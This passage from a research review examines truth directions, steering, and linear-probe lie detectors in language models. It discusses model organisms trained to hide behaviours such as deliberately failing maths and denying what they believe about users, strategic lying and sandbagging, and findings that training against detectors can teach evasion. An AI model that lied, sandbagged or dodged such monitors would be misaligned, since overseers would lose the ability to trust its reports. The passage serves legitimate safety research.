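The same statements appear under both instructions, so a feature that tracked only whether they were false would rank last. The top features could reflect either the lie or the instruction, whose wording also differs ("dishonest" and "incorrectly").

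Gemma often didn't follow the deceptive instruction, which offers a way to distinguish a feature for lying from a feature for the instruction itself. On a collection of general claims, Gemma was 79% accurate under the truthful instruction, so reversing every answer would have left it 21% accurate. Its accuracy under the deceptive instruction was 43%. When Gemma doesn't follow that instruction, a feature for lying should be inactive, while a feature for the instruction should stay active. Long and colleagues don't report this comparison, and they didn't test whether changing the features changes the answer.

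Tests in which no prompt explicitly told the model to lie give more reason for caution. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025) found that features automatically labelled as "deception" rarely became active when models lied strategically to win a game. These features may respond to text about deception rather than to the model's own lying. In a separate test on insider trading, patterns across many unlabelled features did separate deceptive responses from compliant ones, though the researchers call their findings preliminary.

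### Chance findings and unstable dictionaries

A search through a large dictionary will turn up some features that seem to track truth only by chance. Even if none of 131,072 features were related to truth, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would pass about 1,300 of them. Testing the selected features on new data guards against this. *Falsehood and Impossibility* used the same small dataset to choose its features and to display them, and it presents them only as candidates. One was active on 9% of paradoxical prompts and on no other prompts.

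Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the error rate with *knockoffs*. These are artificial copies that preserve the correlations among the features but have no link to the labels beyond what the real features already provide. A classifier trained on both gives each feature a weight β and its copy a weight β̃, and the feature's score is

W = |β| − |β̃|

Scores for irrelevant features should be negative as often as positive, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features of Pythia-70M on film-review sentiment. The method selected 129 features, using a cut-off set so that no more than 10% of those selected should be false discoveries on average.

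The classifier tends to drop redundant features, so a rejected feature may still carry information about sentiment. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations therefore goes too far. The guarantee also depends on how well a bell curve fits features that are often exactly zero.

Even a genuine feature may be missing from another SAE trained on the same model and data. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values, then paired up their features. They counted a feature as shared if its encoding and decoding directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. By this measure, two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Among nine smaller SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features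 had clear interpretations.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that unfamiliar training text caused the instability, so they trained SAEs on text that the model itself had generated. These SAEs were more stable than SAEs trained on instruction data that the model had not been trained on, but not more stable than SAEs trained on ordinary web text. On Llama 3.1 8B, 9% of features matched with the model's own text and 9–11% with web text.

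Instability between training runs undermines the idea that a single SAE feature labelled "false" is a basic unit of the model's own processing. Anyone who finds such a feature should check whether it reappears in an SAE trained with different starting values. An unstable SAE can still keep the truth signal, though. One run might divide falsehood by topic and another by sentence type, and a probe on all the features could work equally well in both.

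### Inspecting what a classifier relies on

The clearest advantage of sparse features is that researchers can examine them one at a time. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, a single feature identified fake news with an AUROC of 0.97, but its description was "references to conspiracy theories and secretive organizations". The feature apparently detected a topic common in the fake articles rather than falsehood, so it would probably miss a false report about interest rates.

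Another feature separated AI-written from human-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the data and found that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They made the same discovery with an ordinary probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. Sparse features still make this work easier, because public databases already describe many of them and because the features break a classifier into parts that a researcher can check separately.

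The automatic descriptions of features need checking. One feature detected places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.99, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

A probe can also take sparse features as its inputs. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) trains a logistic regression on SAE features to distinguish prompts containing a true claim from prompts containing a false one, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. This probe is still fitted to labels, so it can learn a confounder, but a researcher can read the short list of features it uses and remove any that describe a topic. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this kind of pruning on three tasks where the test data differed from the training data, using a language model to judge which features were relevant. Pruning raised the AUROC by 0.02 on one task and 0.05 on another, and didn't help on the third, so misleading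 features explained only a small part of the failure to transfer.

None of these comparisons directly tests whether a sparse feature separates truth from topic. A researcher could test this by choosing a feature using statements about cities, applying it unchanged to statements about chemistry, negated statements and translations, and comparing it with a linear probe trained on the same examples. If the feature still distinguished true statements from false ones where the probe failed, that would be the first good evidence that sparsity helps to isolate truth.

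## What do these results mean for steering models and detecting lies?

A high AUROC on true and false statements does not guarantee that a truth direction will work for steering or lie detection. Steering a model towards truth requires a direction that affects what the model writes, while detecting its lies requires a score that stays reliable on kinds of lies that nobody labelled in advance.

### Early steering with attention heads

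Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known early method in *Inference-Time Intervention*. Each layer of LLaMA-7B divides its attention step among 32 heads, so the model has 1,024 heads in all. The researchers trained a linear probe on each head's output, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and kept the heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes, the method replaces the output h of each chosen head with

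h + ασθ

Here θ is the difference-of-means direction, scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ. Heads whose outputs normally vary more along θ therefore get a larger shift. The number α sets the overall strength.

Li, Patel and colleagues needed only a few hundred labelled examples to raise Alpaca's truthfulness score from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger steering made the answers less helpful, since a model can avoid saying anything false by saying very little, so they chose the steering strength α to balance truthfulness and helpfulness. In later comparisons, the same method had a more serious side effect: it lowered scores on several factual benchmarks other than TruthfulQA.

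*Truth Forest* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) steered the model along several directions instead of one. If truth is represented along more than one direction, steering along only one changes just part of the signal. The researchers trained several probes and constrained their directions to be at right angles. They also trained on activations from many positions in an answer, because steering has to work before the answer is complete. Llama-2-7B's truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose from 40.8% to 74.5%.

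The directions are at right angles because of the constraint, so their angles don't show that the model has several independent truth signals. Using more directions can also change the activation more. Four equal pushes at right angles move it twice as far as one push of the same size, so a fair comparison would hold the total distance constant. TruthX and TruthFlow later made the edit depend on the activation or the question, but their gains also transferred poorly beyond TruthfulQA.

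### Changing a verdict of true or false

Marks and Tegmark studied steering in a more controlled setting, where the model only had to label a statement TRUE or FALSE. They first found which activations influence the label. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and layer at a time.

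Copying activations changed the model's verdict at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the final position, where the model was about to write its label. At the end of the statement, the model has read the whole claim but is not yet preparing a particular word. Marks and Tegmark therefore suspected that the activations there store whether the statement is true, and they chose that position for steering.

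Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the model's preference for TRUE. The effect of steering false statements is

(D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

Suppose D is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and steering raises D for false statements to 0.5. The effect is the increase divided by the original gap, 1.1/1.4, or 0.79. An effect of 1 means that steering makes the model label false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. A matching formula measures the effect of steering true statements toward FALSE.

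All the test statements were Spanish translations. The table compares two difference-of-means directions computed from other material. The second comes from the text with likely and unlikely last words that was also used to test whether predictability explains transfer.

| Direction computed from | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
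| Statements about cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first row is good evidence that a direction found on one subject can control verdicts on another. The second row makes this harder to interpret, because a direction for likelihood, which is generally a poor truth probe, had much of the same effect. True translations are nearly always the more predictable ones, so some of the steering may have worked by making a statement seem familiar rather than true.

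The truth direction did better in every column, so likelihood doesn't explain the whole effect. Steering negated translations would be a stricter test, because true negated translations are usually less predictable than false ones. A truth direction should still push the verdict towards TRUE, whereas a direction for a close match between two words should push it towards FALSE if the model applies the "not" afterwards.

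The experiment shows that the direction influences the model's judgement of a statement, but even complete success on this test would not give engineers a way to make a model truthful. Pushing a false statement towards TRUE makes the model's verdict wrong. A useful steering method has to make the model choose better answers without being told which ones are correct.

### Why did the general direction make answers worse?

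The steering experiment in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, from February 2026, is closer to that goal. Ying and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,024 questions from a checked version of SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type from another question, so that one person's name competed with another's. They then measured

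diff = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after steering at layer 15. Using the same erasure procedure that had separated general from specific directions in their probing work, they obtained 14 domain-specific directions and one general direction.

Steering along the domain-specific directions raised diff by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Diff is a difference of logarithms, so raising it by 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by e^0.05, or about 1.05. If the correct answer was 3 times as likely as the wrong one, it would become 3.15 times as likely with the domain-specific directions and 2.80 times as likely with the general direction, remaining the more likely answer in both cases.

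Steering also had almost no effect when the model started out favouring the wrong answer, which is where it would be most useful. The changes were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, on the tenth of questions where the model was already most confident. The directions that helped made the wrong answer less likely but left the probability of the correct answer unchanged. The wrong answer came from an unrelated question, so the model would seldom have written it anyway. A higher diff therefore needn't mean more truthful answers. Ying and colleagues describe the effects as modest and say that steering adjusted confidence rather than reliably changing answers.

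They suggest two explanations for the difference between the directions. One is that SimpleQA tests only factual knowledge, while the general direction also had to fit examples of sycophantic lying. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which supports this explanation. The other is that the general direction is a sum of narrower directions, and only the narrower ones influence what the model writes. A probe could then read the sum even though the model didn't use it as a unit.

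The first explanation fits the results better. If the effects of small pushes roughly add up, a sum of helpful directions should help, so the second explanation accounts for the harm only if some of the narrower directions are themselves harmful. The procedure also removes the general direction before finding the domain-specific ones, so they are all at right angles to it. The general direction therefore can't be a sum of the 14 directions in the experiment, although it could be a sum of others. A useful test would be to fit a new general direction without the sycophancy examples. If those examples caused the harm, the new direction should no longer lower diff.

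Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions may be good enough for monitoring, but that reliable steering seems to need domain-specific ones. The conclusion about monitoring is based on large differences in AUROC, but the one about steering is better treated as a hypothesis because it is based on changes of a few per cent in one 8-billion-parameter model.

### A persona that bypasses the truth signal

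Another way to test a direction's importance is to remove it. If the model relies on the direction to produce an answer, the answer should change. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tried this on Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. Each model took on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500 and judged false claims that people believed at the time.

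As ordinary assistants, the models called 3–6% of these claims true. In character, they called 41–89% of them true, and the truth probes' readings also moved towards "true". Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0–13%, which suggests that the persona changes the answers mostly through something other than those directions. For example, if the persona raised the share of claims called true from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would lower it only to about 57%.

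Ghosh then looked at the position where the model generates its answer. A probe's readings there correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe's direction accounted for only 1–18% of the persona's effect, so some other feature must carry most of it. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences, and when fine-tuning rather than a prompt produced the persona.

A small example shows how a signal can be easy to read and still matter little. Suppose a claim from 1500 sits at (−1, −1) for the assistant and at (1, 1) for the scholar, and the model's tendency to answer "true" is

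0.1 × first coordinate + 0.9 × second coordinate

This gives a tendency of −1 for the assistant and 1 for the scholar. A probe on the first coordinate detects the persona's effect perfectly. But if an experimenter sets that coordinate to 0, the tendencies become −0.9 and 0.9, so the gap between them shrinks by only 10%, from 2 to 1.8.

If the experimenter instead adds the difference of means, (2, 2), to the assistant's activation, the assistant answers exactly as the scholar does. Adding a direction can therefore have a large effect in the same model where removing one has a small effect, because the difference of means includes everything that changes with the answer. This may partly explain why Marks and Tegmark found strong effects with the difference of means and much weaker ones with logistic regression in the 13B model.

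The two experiments also differ in what can determine the model's answer. In Marks and Tegmark's prompts, only the statement itself could decide the verdict. A model playing a scholar can also answer by predicting what the scholar would say, without using its own assessment of the statement. The truth direction could therefore matter in Marks and Tegmark's prompts but have little effect when the model plays a scholar.

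Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less confident about the mechanism, and used only linear probes. Removing a few directions can leave copies of the same information elsewhere, or information that only a nonlinear classifier could detect. So a small effect from removal is stronger evidence against a role for those directions than against a role for truth in general.

Sturgeon and colleagues had found that prompting a model to play a historical character changed its truth representations very little, which seems to conflict with the shifts Ghosh observed. The sizes of the shifts are hard to compare because the studies used different claims and measures. Both results still weaken the link between a probe's reading and the model's reply. In Sturgeon's study, the replies changed while the reading mostly stayed the same. The shifts in the reading that Ghosh observed contributed little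 to the replies.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models also encode traits such as assertiveness differently under different personas, and that these differences affect both probes and steering. Researchers usually compute directions under the default assistant persona, and these results are another reason to test them under other personas, although the paper isn't about truth.

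### Deception probes and false alarms

A lie detector can work even if the direction it reads has no influence on the model's answer, just as a smoke alarm works even though smoke doesn't cause fire. The detector only needs a signal that reliably accompanies lying.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe on simple facts that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. They tested it on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading or sandbagging. A reply's score is the average of the probe's scores for its tokens. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a cut-off meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

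*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated this work and found that the published code didn't match the method. The method called for a cut-off that 1% of ordinary replies exceeded, but the code pooled the tokens from all those replies and set a cut-off that 1% of tokens exceeded. After the correction, the detection rate was 73.2%.

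The two cut-offs can differ because long replies contribute more tokens. Suppose 980 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and another 20 have 10 tokens each, all scoring 5. A cut-off of 1 would then flag about 0.1% of tokens (200 of 196,200) but 2% of replies (20 of 1,000). The real detection rate fell after the correction, so the original cut-off must have been too low and must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

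An AUROC would not have revealed this mistake, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Using a detector requires choosing a cut-off, and small errors in that choice matter a great deal when lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are lies. A detector that catches 73.2% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies would raise about 73 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. That might be acceptable for choosing which conversations a person should read, but it would not justify treating a flagged model as dishonest.

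### Four detectors on 31 models

Most earlier work had tested detectors on models no more capable than Llama 3.3 70B, and one study had found that probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. This raised the possibility that lies become harder to detect as models improve. Cooney and colleagues tested this possibility on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

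They instructed the models to lie about trivia, using 64 prompts that encouraged lying for different reasons and 64 that encouraged honesty. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to maintain the lie if anyone challenged it. The researchers compared four detectors:

- **A judge.** GPT-5.5 Pro reads the conversation, including the model's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes before answering), but not the system prompt. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.
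- **The deception probe** from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, with the corrected cut-off.
- **A follow-up probe.** Someone asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activation where the model answers yes or no.
- **Unrelated questions.** This method comes from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The model answers 50 yes/no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie, and a classifier looks for a pattern in how strongly it prefers each "yes" to "no".

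Cooney and colleagues trained their own follow-up probe on data that includes models that lie and then confess, and models that lie and then deny it. An honest model and one that denies its lie both answer "no", so the probe can't separate them by detecting that word. Like the forced wrong answers in von Klinski and colleagues' probe, these examples break a link between the label and the word the model is about to produce.

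All four detectors were more accurate on more capable models. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and a detector's accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. This is encouraging, but it applies only to models that followed an instruction to lie. The researchers acknowledge that some prompts involve role-play, and that a model in character might represent the false answer as true. The models also had no instruction to hide the lie from anyone reading their reasoning.

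### Lies that come from training

A monitor would matter most for a model that had acquired a hidden goal in training and lied to protect it. Researchers imitate this with *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. But fine-tuning a model to deny something doesn't ensure that it believes otherwise. The model might issue the denial automatically, or it might have come to believe it. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

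Low scores on such models are therefore hard to interpret. For instance, Moustafa and colleagues' probes scored near chance on models that deny knowing the user's gender. The probes may have missed the lies, or some of the models may not have been lying.

Cooney and colleagues built 13 new model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected the model's responses under it, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and then fine-tuned the model on those responses without the prompt. Some of the models invent academic citations, some deliberately fail maths questions asked in English, and some act on a fixed belief about the user's gender. All of them deny the behaviour when asked.

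The gender models are an example of hidden belief. When a user asks one of them to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes *allée*, the feminine form. When the user asks directly about their gender, the model reasons that it knows the answer but should deny it, and then replies that it has no such information.

To check that the models hadn't just memorised these responses, the researchers asked new questions where the belief was relevant but not mentioned. The gender models behaved as expected in 60% of cases when based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when based on Qwen 3.6. The models that fail maths questions reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems. For comparison, an earlier model organism meant to believe the user was female assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

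The next table gives median results for the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
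| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Cooney and colleagues trained each detector from scratch on every model organism, so the drops don't arise simply because fine-tuning moved the relevant direction. The deception probe and the follow-up probe have the same AUROC on trained lies, meaning they rank lies above honest replies equally often. Their balanced accuracies are very different because the deception probe's cut-off is in the wrong place for these conversations. Moving the cut-off would help, but if the scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of at most about 0.68. To find the best cut-off, the developer would also need labelled lies of the kind they hope to discover.

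Training isn't the only cause of the drops. The deception probe and the unrelated questions also did badly on unmodified models that received the secret about the user's gender in a system prompt. Their problem seems to be the kind of lie, since denying knowledge of a user differs from giving a wrong answer to a trivia question. The follow-up probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably did cause its later decline.

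The judge did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had discarded responses in which the chain of thought showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, so the remaining lies were ones that a reader of the chain of thought could be expected to catch. A model that lied without writing down its reasons would be harder to catch.

Every test of lie detection has this selection problem. To label a reply as a lie, someone has to establish that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect, and detection rates may be lower for other lies.

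### Choosing data for a detector

Ying and colleagues recommend training detectors on the most varied data available, but they warn that new kinds of deception may still escape detection. Liu and colleagues' results support the recommendation, since their probes improved far more with additional tasks than with additional examples of each task. But variety alone isn't enough. When Cooney and colleagues trained the deception probe on more varied instructions, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

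The kind of variety probably matters more than the amount. Adding topics won't help if every false answer still follows an instruction to deceive. Negated statements, forced wrong answers and liars who deny lying are useful because they separate truth from polarity, obedience and the next word. Test data should include such cases even when the training data does, and should also separate truth from some property the designers didn't have in mind. In Gemma 4, for instance, one probe passed all of von Klinski and colleagues' confounder tests but still failed on characters.

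Cooney and colleagues suggest training detectors on many different model organisms and reading several layers at once. Both are reasonable next steps, but the models they tested are limited stand-ins for a real threat. All 13 come from two closely related Qwen models, and all learned to lie by imitating responses to a prompt. Lying that emerged during another stage of training could look different inside the model.

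None of the 13 learned to evade a detector, either. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that using a lie detector in training can make a model more honest or better at escaping detection. A developer who trains against a detector therefore needs other evidence of honesty, because both outcomes would reduce the number of alarms.

### What can a detector's score support?

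Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The *weak hope* is that a detector adds useful evidence to a wider investigation, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying. The *strong hope* is that a detector can support a confident claim about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain harmful goal.

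Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding such a goal. The developer asks about it, the model denies it, and the detector raises no alarm. If the detector is right about 65% of lies and 65% of honest replies, the chance of a hidden goal becomes

(0.20 × 0.35) / (0.20 × 0.35 + 0.80 × 0.65) = 0.12

A fall from 20% to 12% is useful, but 12% is still far too high for a safety guarantee. The best result for a probe on GLM 5.1, one of the more capable models in the study, was a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on prompted lies. At that accuracy, instead of 65%, the chance would fall to about 2%. This holds only if the probe is as accurate on a goal acquired in training, and the drops on the model organisms give good reason to doubt that.

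If the detector misses a lie because it responds to the wrong feature, it will probably miss the same lie every time the question is asked, so ten readings that show no lie may be little more informative than one. Methods with different weaknesses are more informative together. A developer could combine a probe with a reading of the chain of thought and with indirect tests like the French translation, which revealed the hidden belief without a direct question about it.

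Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from achieving the strong hope, but that the weak one remains plausible. An alarm from a probe can be a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence about what the model believes.
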